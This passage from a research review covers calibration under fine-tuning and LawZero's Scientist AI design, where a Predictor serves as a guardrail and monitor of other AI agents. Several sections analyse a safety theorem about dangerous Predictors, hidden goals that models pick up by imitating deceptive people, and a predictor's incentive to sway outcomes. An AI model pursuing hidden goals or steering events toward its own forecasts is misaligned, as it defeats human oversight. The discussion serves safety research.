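The texture photographs adjust a model's confidence after training. Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, use unfamiliar inputs during fine-tuning instead. Their method is Bayesian. It treats the weights as uncertain and starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before the model sees the task data. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, set out the derivation in full:

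1. The base prior $p(\theta)$ favours weights close to the pretrained ones. The final layer is new, so its weights are centred on zero.
2. The developer collects context inputs, which differ in a meaningful way from the training data.
3. A cost $c(\theta)$ measures how far the model's scores for the classes are from zero on these inputs. When all the scores are zero, every class has the same probability, so the model is as uncertain as possible.
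4. The method treats "this model is suitably uncertain" as a piece of evidence with likelihood $e^{-c(\theta)}$. Bayes' rule then gives the new prior:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{uncertain}) \propto p(\theta)\,e^{-c(\theta)}$$

5. Fine-tuning learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which together define a distribution $q$. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(y \mid x, \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathbb{E}_q[c(\theta)]$$

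The first term rewards fitting the labels, the second keeps the weights near the base prior, and the third penalises confidence on the context inputs. Each prediction is an average over several sets of weights drawn from $q$.

The new prior has the same form as the tilting formula for reinforcement learning, with the base prior as the reference and the negative cost as the reward, but here the tilt favours uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes and one context input, and the cost is the sum of the squared scores. Scores of 2 and −2 give the first class a probability of 98% and have a cost of 8. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give it 73% and have a cost of 0.5. If the two sets of weights are equally probable under the base prior, the new prior favours the less confident set by $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800 to 1. The full cost also depends on which inputs have similar pretrained features, so scores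 that vary smoothly with those features have a lower cost than erratic ones.

The choice of context inputs matters a great deal. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) created them for an earlier method by adding noise to the training inputs. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) used a related dataset, such as CIFAR-100 images for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Hao, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed generating context inputs with large vision-language models.

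Rudner and colleagues report that their prior significantly improved calibration on image and text classification. It also improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs and selective prediction, in which the model withholds its least certain answers. The clinical follow-up by Lechuga López and colleagues, which used patient records and chest X-rays to predict deaths in hospital, had less favourable calibration results. Its context inputs were corrupted copies of the training data and cases where the record and the X-ray did not seem to match. In the table, selective AUROC measures how well the model separates patients who died from those who survived, averaged over different shares of withheld predictions.

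| Prediction period | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, with the prior | Selective AUROC, ordinary model | Selective AUROC, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.582 | 0.683 |
| 6 months | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.544 | 0.683 |
| 1 year | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.545 | 0.661 |

The model with the prior was much better at choosing which predictions to withhold, but its ECE was slightly higher in all three cases. The differences at three months and one year could be due to chance. The difference for predictions over 48 hours was clearer, with an ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.032 without the prior.

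This may be because the prior pushes predictions for unusual cases towards maximum uncertainty, which with two classes is a 50% chance of death. That is far too high for most hospital patients. A doctor who knew nothing about a patient would start from the average death rate. So the prior can flag unusual cases for review and still make the probabilities less accurate.

### Why fine-tuning on known facts causes overconfidence

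The choice of fine-tuning examples can also damage calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested three families of large language models on seven tasks and found that examples that agree with what the model has already learned cause overconfidence, while examples with new knowledge improve calibration. Real fine-tuning datasets inevitably contain a lot of familiar material because large language models have already learned so much.

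A simplified example shows how this could happen even with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 70% of a group of questions correctly and gives each answer 70% confidence. If the developer fine-tunes it only on the questions it already answers correctly, the log loss is lowest when the model gives those answers 100% confidence. On new, similar questions, the model is still right only 70% of the time, so it is now overconfident by up to 30 percentage points.

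If the data also include questions the model gets wrong, in their natural proportion, and training changes only its overall confidence, the loss is lowest at 70% confidence and the model stays calibrated. By the same reasoning, too many new facts would make it underconfident. In practice, the model also memorizes some of the new answers, so the effect is less clear-cut.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, varies the training strategy across examples according to what the model has already learned. For Llama 3 8B, it reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining performance. The improvement also carried over to tasks outside the training domain.

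This finding may also explain why confident errors rose after SFT in Tülu 3, since general instruction data probably contain many facts that the base model already knew. Nobody seems to have tested this on Tülu 3. The finding may be compatible with *Know When You're Wrong*, where SFT repaired calibration even though some of the training answers came from the model itself. Those data also included the yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was correct, which could supply the evidence of error that is missing when a model trains only on things it knows.

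### Keeping the pretraining objective during fine-tuning

Another way to limit the damage is to continue some pretraining during fine-tuning. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) tested this in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. They used RoBERTa, a small language model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and first checked its calibration on hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was 0.039 on Wikipedia text and between 0.027 and 0.075 on six other datasets. With half the words hidden, its ECE on the Wikipedia text rose only to 0.043.

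They then fine-tuned the model to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Its ECE was 0.024 on other Quora questions but 0.101 on pairs of sentences from Twitter. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, had found almost the same gap. After three passes through the data, the fine-tuned model was also nearly 100% confident about passages from Wikipedia, which weren't examples of the task.

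To prevent this, He and colleagues added a second task to fine-tuning. While learning to classify, the model also had to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, with probabilities close to those of the original pretrained model. The added loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{pretrained}}\,\|\,p_{\text{fine-tuned}}\bigr)$$

averaged over the hidden words. This is a forward KL penalty, but on ordinary text instead of the model's answers to the task. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of ordinary fine-tuning.

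| Task | Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the hidden-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Same source as training | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| | Different source | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| Do two texts mean the same? | Same source as training | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| | Different source | 0.101 | 0.013 |
| Which ending makes sense? | Same source as training | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| | Different source | 0.088 | 0.052 |

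Accuracy never fell by more than a percentage point, and on the Twitter pairs it hardly changed, so higher accuracy can't explain the large drop in ECE there. The choice of text also seems to matter, since ECE on Twitter was 0.065 when the model filled in words from the Quora questions instead of Wikipedia. But that version also learned from the original words rather than the pretrained model's probabilities, so the text may not account for the whole difference.

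The hidden-word task isn't the only possible cause of the improvement, because the method also penalized large internal representations. On the task of choosing an ending, most of the error on unfamiliar data remained until the team added label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to the wrong options. Label smoothing lowered ECE from 0.052 to 0.016. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and has no special connection to pretraining, reached 0.019.

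Training only a small LoRA adapter was less reliable. It reduced ECE on unfamiliar data for all three tasks, but on familiar data for the third task it raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.051 and lowered accuracy by four points.

### What carries over to generative models

In the image experiments, a model trained from scratch learns only from the examples for one task, while the fine-tuned model has also learned from a pretraining set that may contain millions or billions more. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of much more data, but not the effect of starting from existing weights when the total amount of data is the same. A large language model trained from scratch would get its own pretraining, so the classifier results are not evidence against proposals to train a large predictor from scratch, such as Scientist AI.

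The classifiers' fixed list of labels also makes uncertainty easier to define. Equal probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are a reasonable expression of ignorance, but a language model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would produce gibberish. A generative version of the uncertainty-aware prior would have to spread probability over plausible meanings, or train the model to answer "I don't know". It would also need context inputs that are clearly outside the training data, which are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web.

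None of these classifier experiments measured output diversity. Each input has only one correct label, so they can't show whether valid alternatives would survive.

The results on known facts are the easiest to apply because they come from large language models and concern ordinary fine-tuning data. Before training on an SFT dataset, a developer could check how much of it the model can already answer. A simple counterpart to keeping the pretraining objective is to mix ordinary documents into SFT and penalise changes in the model's predictions on them. But a generative model could keep its original probabilities on web pages and still become overconfident in the chat format, so a developer would need to measure calibration in chat as well.

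## Scientist AI: calibrated prediction by fine-tuning or by training from scratch

The methods so far try to preserve or restore calibration in models that developers train for other purposes. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to train a model whose only task is to give accurate probabilities. It calls this model the Predictor and the whole design Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory and specifies that training starts from random weights. LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing language models, so the choice of starting model matters a great deal to the proposal.

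### The probability of a text and the probability that it is true

A language model's probability for the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" measures how likely those words are to appear in a text. That probability is tiny for almost any complete sentence, including this one and its opposite. The Predictor would instead estimate the probability that it will rain in Montreal that day. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as an example output.

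For many short factual questions, the two kinds of probability roughly agree, because most texts give the right answer. They differ on questions that people often get wrong. If 80% of the web pages that answer a medical question repeat a popular myth, a language model that predicts these pages perfectly gives the myth a probability of 80%, and more pretraining on similar pages wouldn't correct this.

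A developer can instead ask the model whether a claim is true, as Kadavath and colleagues did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio objected that a language model's reply still reflects what some person would say. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that current models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed that this holds when a model recognizes a conspiracy theory, but argued that models still reproduce biases that most people share. He also agreed with Wiblin that language models probably represent the truth internally, because doing so helps them predict text. Scientist AI is meant to give users a way to ask for what the model internally represents as true.

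### From a flat-Earth claim to a probability

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the design with a line from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The Predictor would learn from it as follows:

1. Software records that the Society made this claim in 2025. The record is true whether or not the claim is. The paper calls such a record a communication act, and reserves a separate "factual syntax" for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements.
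2. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the record. One of them must be the claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upward. Another might be that the Society's members share a false belief.
3. The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the whole dataset.
4. A user can then ask about the Earth's acceleration in the factual syntax, and the Predictor returns the probability that the claim is true.

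The training target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior. In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the prior was a model's distribution over answers. Here it is a distribution over causal accounts of how the world works, and it favours accounts with short descriptions.

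Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior gives the acceleration claim a probability of 50%. The Society exists to promote such ideas, so it might publish the claim with a probability of 95% if it is true and 90% if it is false. Seeing the claim then raises its probability only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

A thousand websites that copied the page would add almost no evidence for its claim, because people would copy it about as often whether the claim was true or false. But those copies could noticeably change a language model's predictions. Measurements are much stronger evidence. Gravity is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, which is hard to explain if the whole Earth is accelerating at one rate. If that variation had a probability of 0.1% under the Society's theory and nearly 100% otherwise, the claim's probability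 would fall to about 0.1%.

Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. This loss resembles a proper scoring rule, except that the target is the posterior instead of the observed outcome. They don't specify a particular loss or a complete algorithm for labelling the data.

The requirement covers every question, so it is much stronger than calibration on the top answer. In the earlier survey example, a developer could ask for the probability that a randomly chosen respondent picked each reply, and an ideal Predictor would return 60%, 30% and 10%. A story has too many possible versions to ask about each one, but the paper argues that a developer could still recover ordinary next-token probabilities by asking, for each token, whether the text continues with it. A Predictor could therefore, in principle, keep a base model's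 range of texts. The paper calls this an engineering requirement and doesn't test it.

The design also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary software queries the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that revealing this number would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

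Finally, training must not reward the Predictor for anything that happens after people act on its answers. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance and illustrates it with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then deliberately loses the game. A model rewarded for the success of its future forecasts would have a similar incentive to influence events. The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses for their effect on raters.

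### Two experimental tracks

Bengio described two kinds of experiment in the interview, recorded in April 2026. The podcast's written summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), lists the same two.

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | An existing pretrained model, perhaps one without reinforcement learning |
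| Size | Under about 10 billion weights | Larger and more capable models |
| Comparison | An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data | The same model after increasing amounts of fine-tuning |
| What it could show | Whether honesty improves without a loss of capability | Whether deceptive behaviour declines as fine-tuning continues |
| Mathematical guarantees | Available if training meets the conditions | Lost |
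| Cost | Within reach of academic groups at this size, but billions of dollars at full scale | Much lower than training the same model from scratch |

At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Bengio thought this would pay for a proof of concept, which could persuade companies or governments to fund a full-scale model. The small runs look affordable, since even the larger Olmo 3 Think 32B cost less than a tenth of the $35 million. However, a Predictor would also need labelled data and an Explainer.

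Bengio doesn't expect the training to cost much more than usual, because only the objective and the data format change. LawZero could reuse the same raw text, neural network designs and optimization methods, and adopt other researchers' advances in memory and continual learning. Developers already collect formal proofs and program outputs to train reasoning models, and these could supply many of the factual records. However, a company that wanted an equally capable Predictor to monitor its existing agent would have to train both models, and Bengio accepted Wiblin's estimate that this would roughly double the computing cost.

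Wiblin suggested that existing language models could also help with the labelling by recording who said what and selecting uncontroversial facts, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. A Predictor trained from random weights could therefore still inherit some of those models' mistakes through its data.

Fine-tuning is faster than training from scratch. According to the podcast summary, some critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, and Bengio's answer is to build early versions that don't meet all the mathematical conditions. He thinks a fine-tuned model would probably be good enough to improve the monitors that companies already use, depending on the amount of fine-tuning.

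But the results of fine-tuning may be hard to interpret. Bengio said that in LawZero's early experiments, a little fine-tuning on anything lowered the benchmark scores of most open-weight models, probably because the models had overfitted the benchmarks. To tell this effect from a real loss of capability, LawZero could fine-tune a second copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary text.

Neither track isolates the effect of the starting point, because the models trained from scratch would be small and the fine-tuned ones large. To isolate it, LawZero could fine-tune the ordinary small model from the first track with the Scientist AI objective and compare it with a Predictor of the same size trained from scratch on the same total amount of data. The earlier comparisons of image classifiers didn't match the amount of data in this way.

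Neither the theory paper nor LawZero's essay reports experimental results. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, and in the later interview he attributed his growing optimism mostly to mathematical work. The strength of the proposal therefore depends on its mathematical assumptions.

### What the safety theorem assumes about the starting weights

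Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn only from labelled data, and say it doesn't start from a pretrained language model. But they say fine-tuning one could provide evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy. They don't discuss how pretrained weights would affect their safety theorem, but the theorem's definitions suggest the effect could be large.

The theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use would raise the chance of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start of training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply the share in any band. At every step of training,

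$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

The argument that $R$ is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to approve 100 unsafe messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This calculation is meant as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. The more general argument is that such coordination is rare under an "unstructured initialization distribution".

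A pretrained language model's errors are highly structured. The model has learned to imitate people who flatter, deceive and pursue goals, and Bengio and colleagues themselves identify this imitation as a likely source of hidden goals. One learned habit, such as treating any friendly message as safe, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one starting model in 1,000 were dangerous because of such a habit, $R$ would be at least $10^{-3}$. With the same $C$ of 1,000, the theorem's upper bound on the risk would be at least 100%, which guarantees nothing.

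An appendix to the paper includes a term for starting distributions that make dangerous Predictors more or less common than a neutral reference would. In its favourable example, the Predictor initially gives probabilities near 50% and so rarely dismisses a serious risk. The paper doesn't estimate the term for a pretrained model, which starts with many confident predictions.

Fine-tuning a single released model also conflicts with the theorem's requirement that training never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. If a developer draws the initial weights from a bell curve, any values are possible, however unlikely. But starting from a fixed checkpoint puts all the initial probability on one model, so the first update that changes its predictions violates the requirement. Adding random noise to the checkpoint's weights might solve this, but someone would still have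 to show that dangerous models are rare among the noisy copies.

Preference tuning has already trained a finished assistant on the kind of signal that consequence-invariance forbids. Even if later fine-tuning followed the rule, the full training history would not. Starting from a base model would avoid this problem, but the base model would still have learned to imitate people and, depending on its midtraining data, perhaps assistants too.

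Starting from random weights doesn't by itself make the theorem's assumption true. The theorem assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare even among those with low loss. A randomly initialized network probably can't carry out a harmful plan, but it almost never has low loss, so its harmlessness is little evidence for the assumption. Bengio and colleagues give a geometric argument for this rarity and acknowledge that experiments could refute it but not certify it. Training from scratch therefore removes a specific reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't prove it.

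The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the starting weights. If training reaches the Bayesian posterior, and the guardrail is adequate when it uses that posterior, the system is safe in the limit. Enough successful fine-tuning could therefore compensate for poor starting weights. Spectrum Tuning is somewhat encouraging, because it brought base and instruction-tuned models equally close to human response distributions. But that experiment measured ordinary answers to known tasks and could easily have missed rare, coordinated errors.

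### A wrong posterior, limited computation and unreliable labels

Even a perfect approximation of the posterior can be wrong if the prior or the data are poor. Suppose ten newspapers report an event, and each report is four times as likely if the event happened than if it didn't. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds of the event by $4^{10}$, or about a million. If all ten copied the same agency story, they multiply the odds by only four. A prior that gives too little weight to copying would make the Predictor extremely overconfident, even if it calculated the posterior correctly.

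Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken, but argue that it should be uncertain where the evidence is weak and that the guardrail should then withhold the answer. Recording the sources also helps, because it can help the Predictor detect copying. These measures are a good response when the Predictor can represent what it is missing, but not when the prior is confidently wrong. The safety theorem doesn't cover this case either. It measures danger using the same posterior, so both the guardrail and the analysis could miss a hazard that barely appears in the data.

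Another objection is that the accuracy claims hold only in the limit. Exact Bayesian inference over so many statements is intractable, and the paper assumes, without proof, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask. If it does, confident errors become rare. For example, the share of questions on which the Predictor is over 95% sure while the posterior is below 90% shrinks towards zero. The paper gives no rate of convergence, so a developer can't calculate how much training would be enough.

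The paper proposes safety margins to allow for the remaining error. If the highest acceptable risk is 1% and the Predictor's estimates are within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the system can release an answer when the estimated risk is below 0.7%. The developer must know the size of the error to use this rule, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work. The convergence assumption also allows rare exceptions, which a determined user could search for, and the paper's guarantee does not cover such attacks.

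Labelling is the least developed part of the design. If the software records a real measurement as somebody's claim, the Predictor loses some evidence. Recording a false claim as a fact is much worse, because the claim then becomes certain in the posterior and other beliefs are adjusted to fit it. The software would therefore label statements from ordinary sources as claims by default. Bengio doesn't think a small percentage of errors would make much difference, but nobody has yet demonstrated an acceptable error rate on a pretraining-sized dataset.

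One problem with this cautious default is that most factual records would come from mathematics, programming and science, so the Predictor would have to extend the factual syntax to politics and psychology, where almost all the data are claims. Bengio expects that the Predictor would have low confidence if it failed to generalize. But it might instead learn the factual syntax as just another style of writing and return what would appear in a textbook.

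Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing a model's answers in the two syntaxes and testing whether they stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would be especially important for a fine-tuned language model, which may have been trained on trillions of tokens without such labels before training on the factual syntax.
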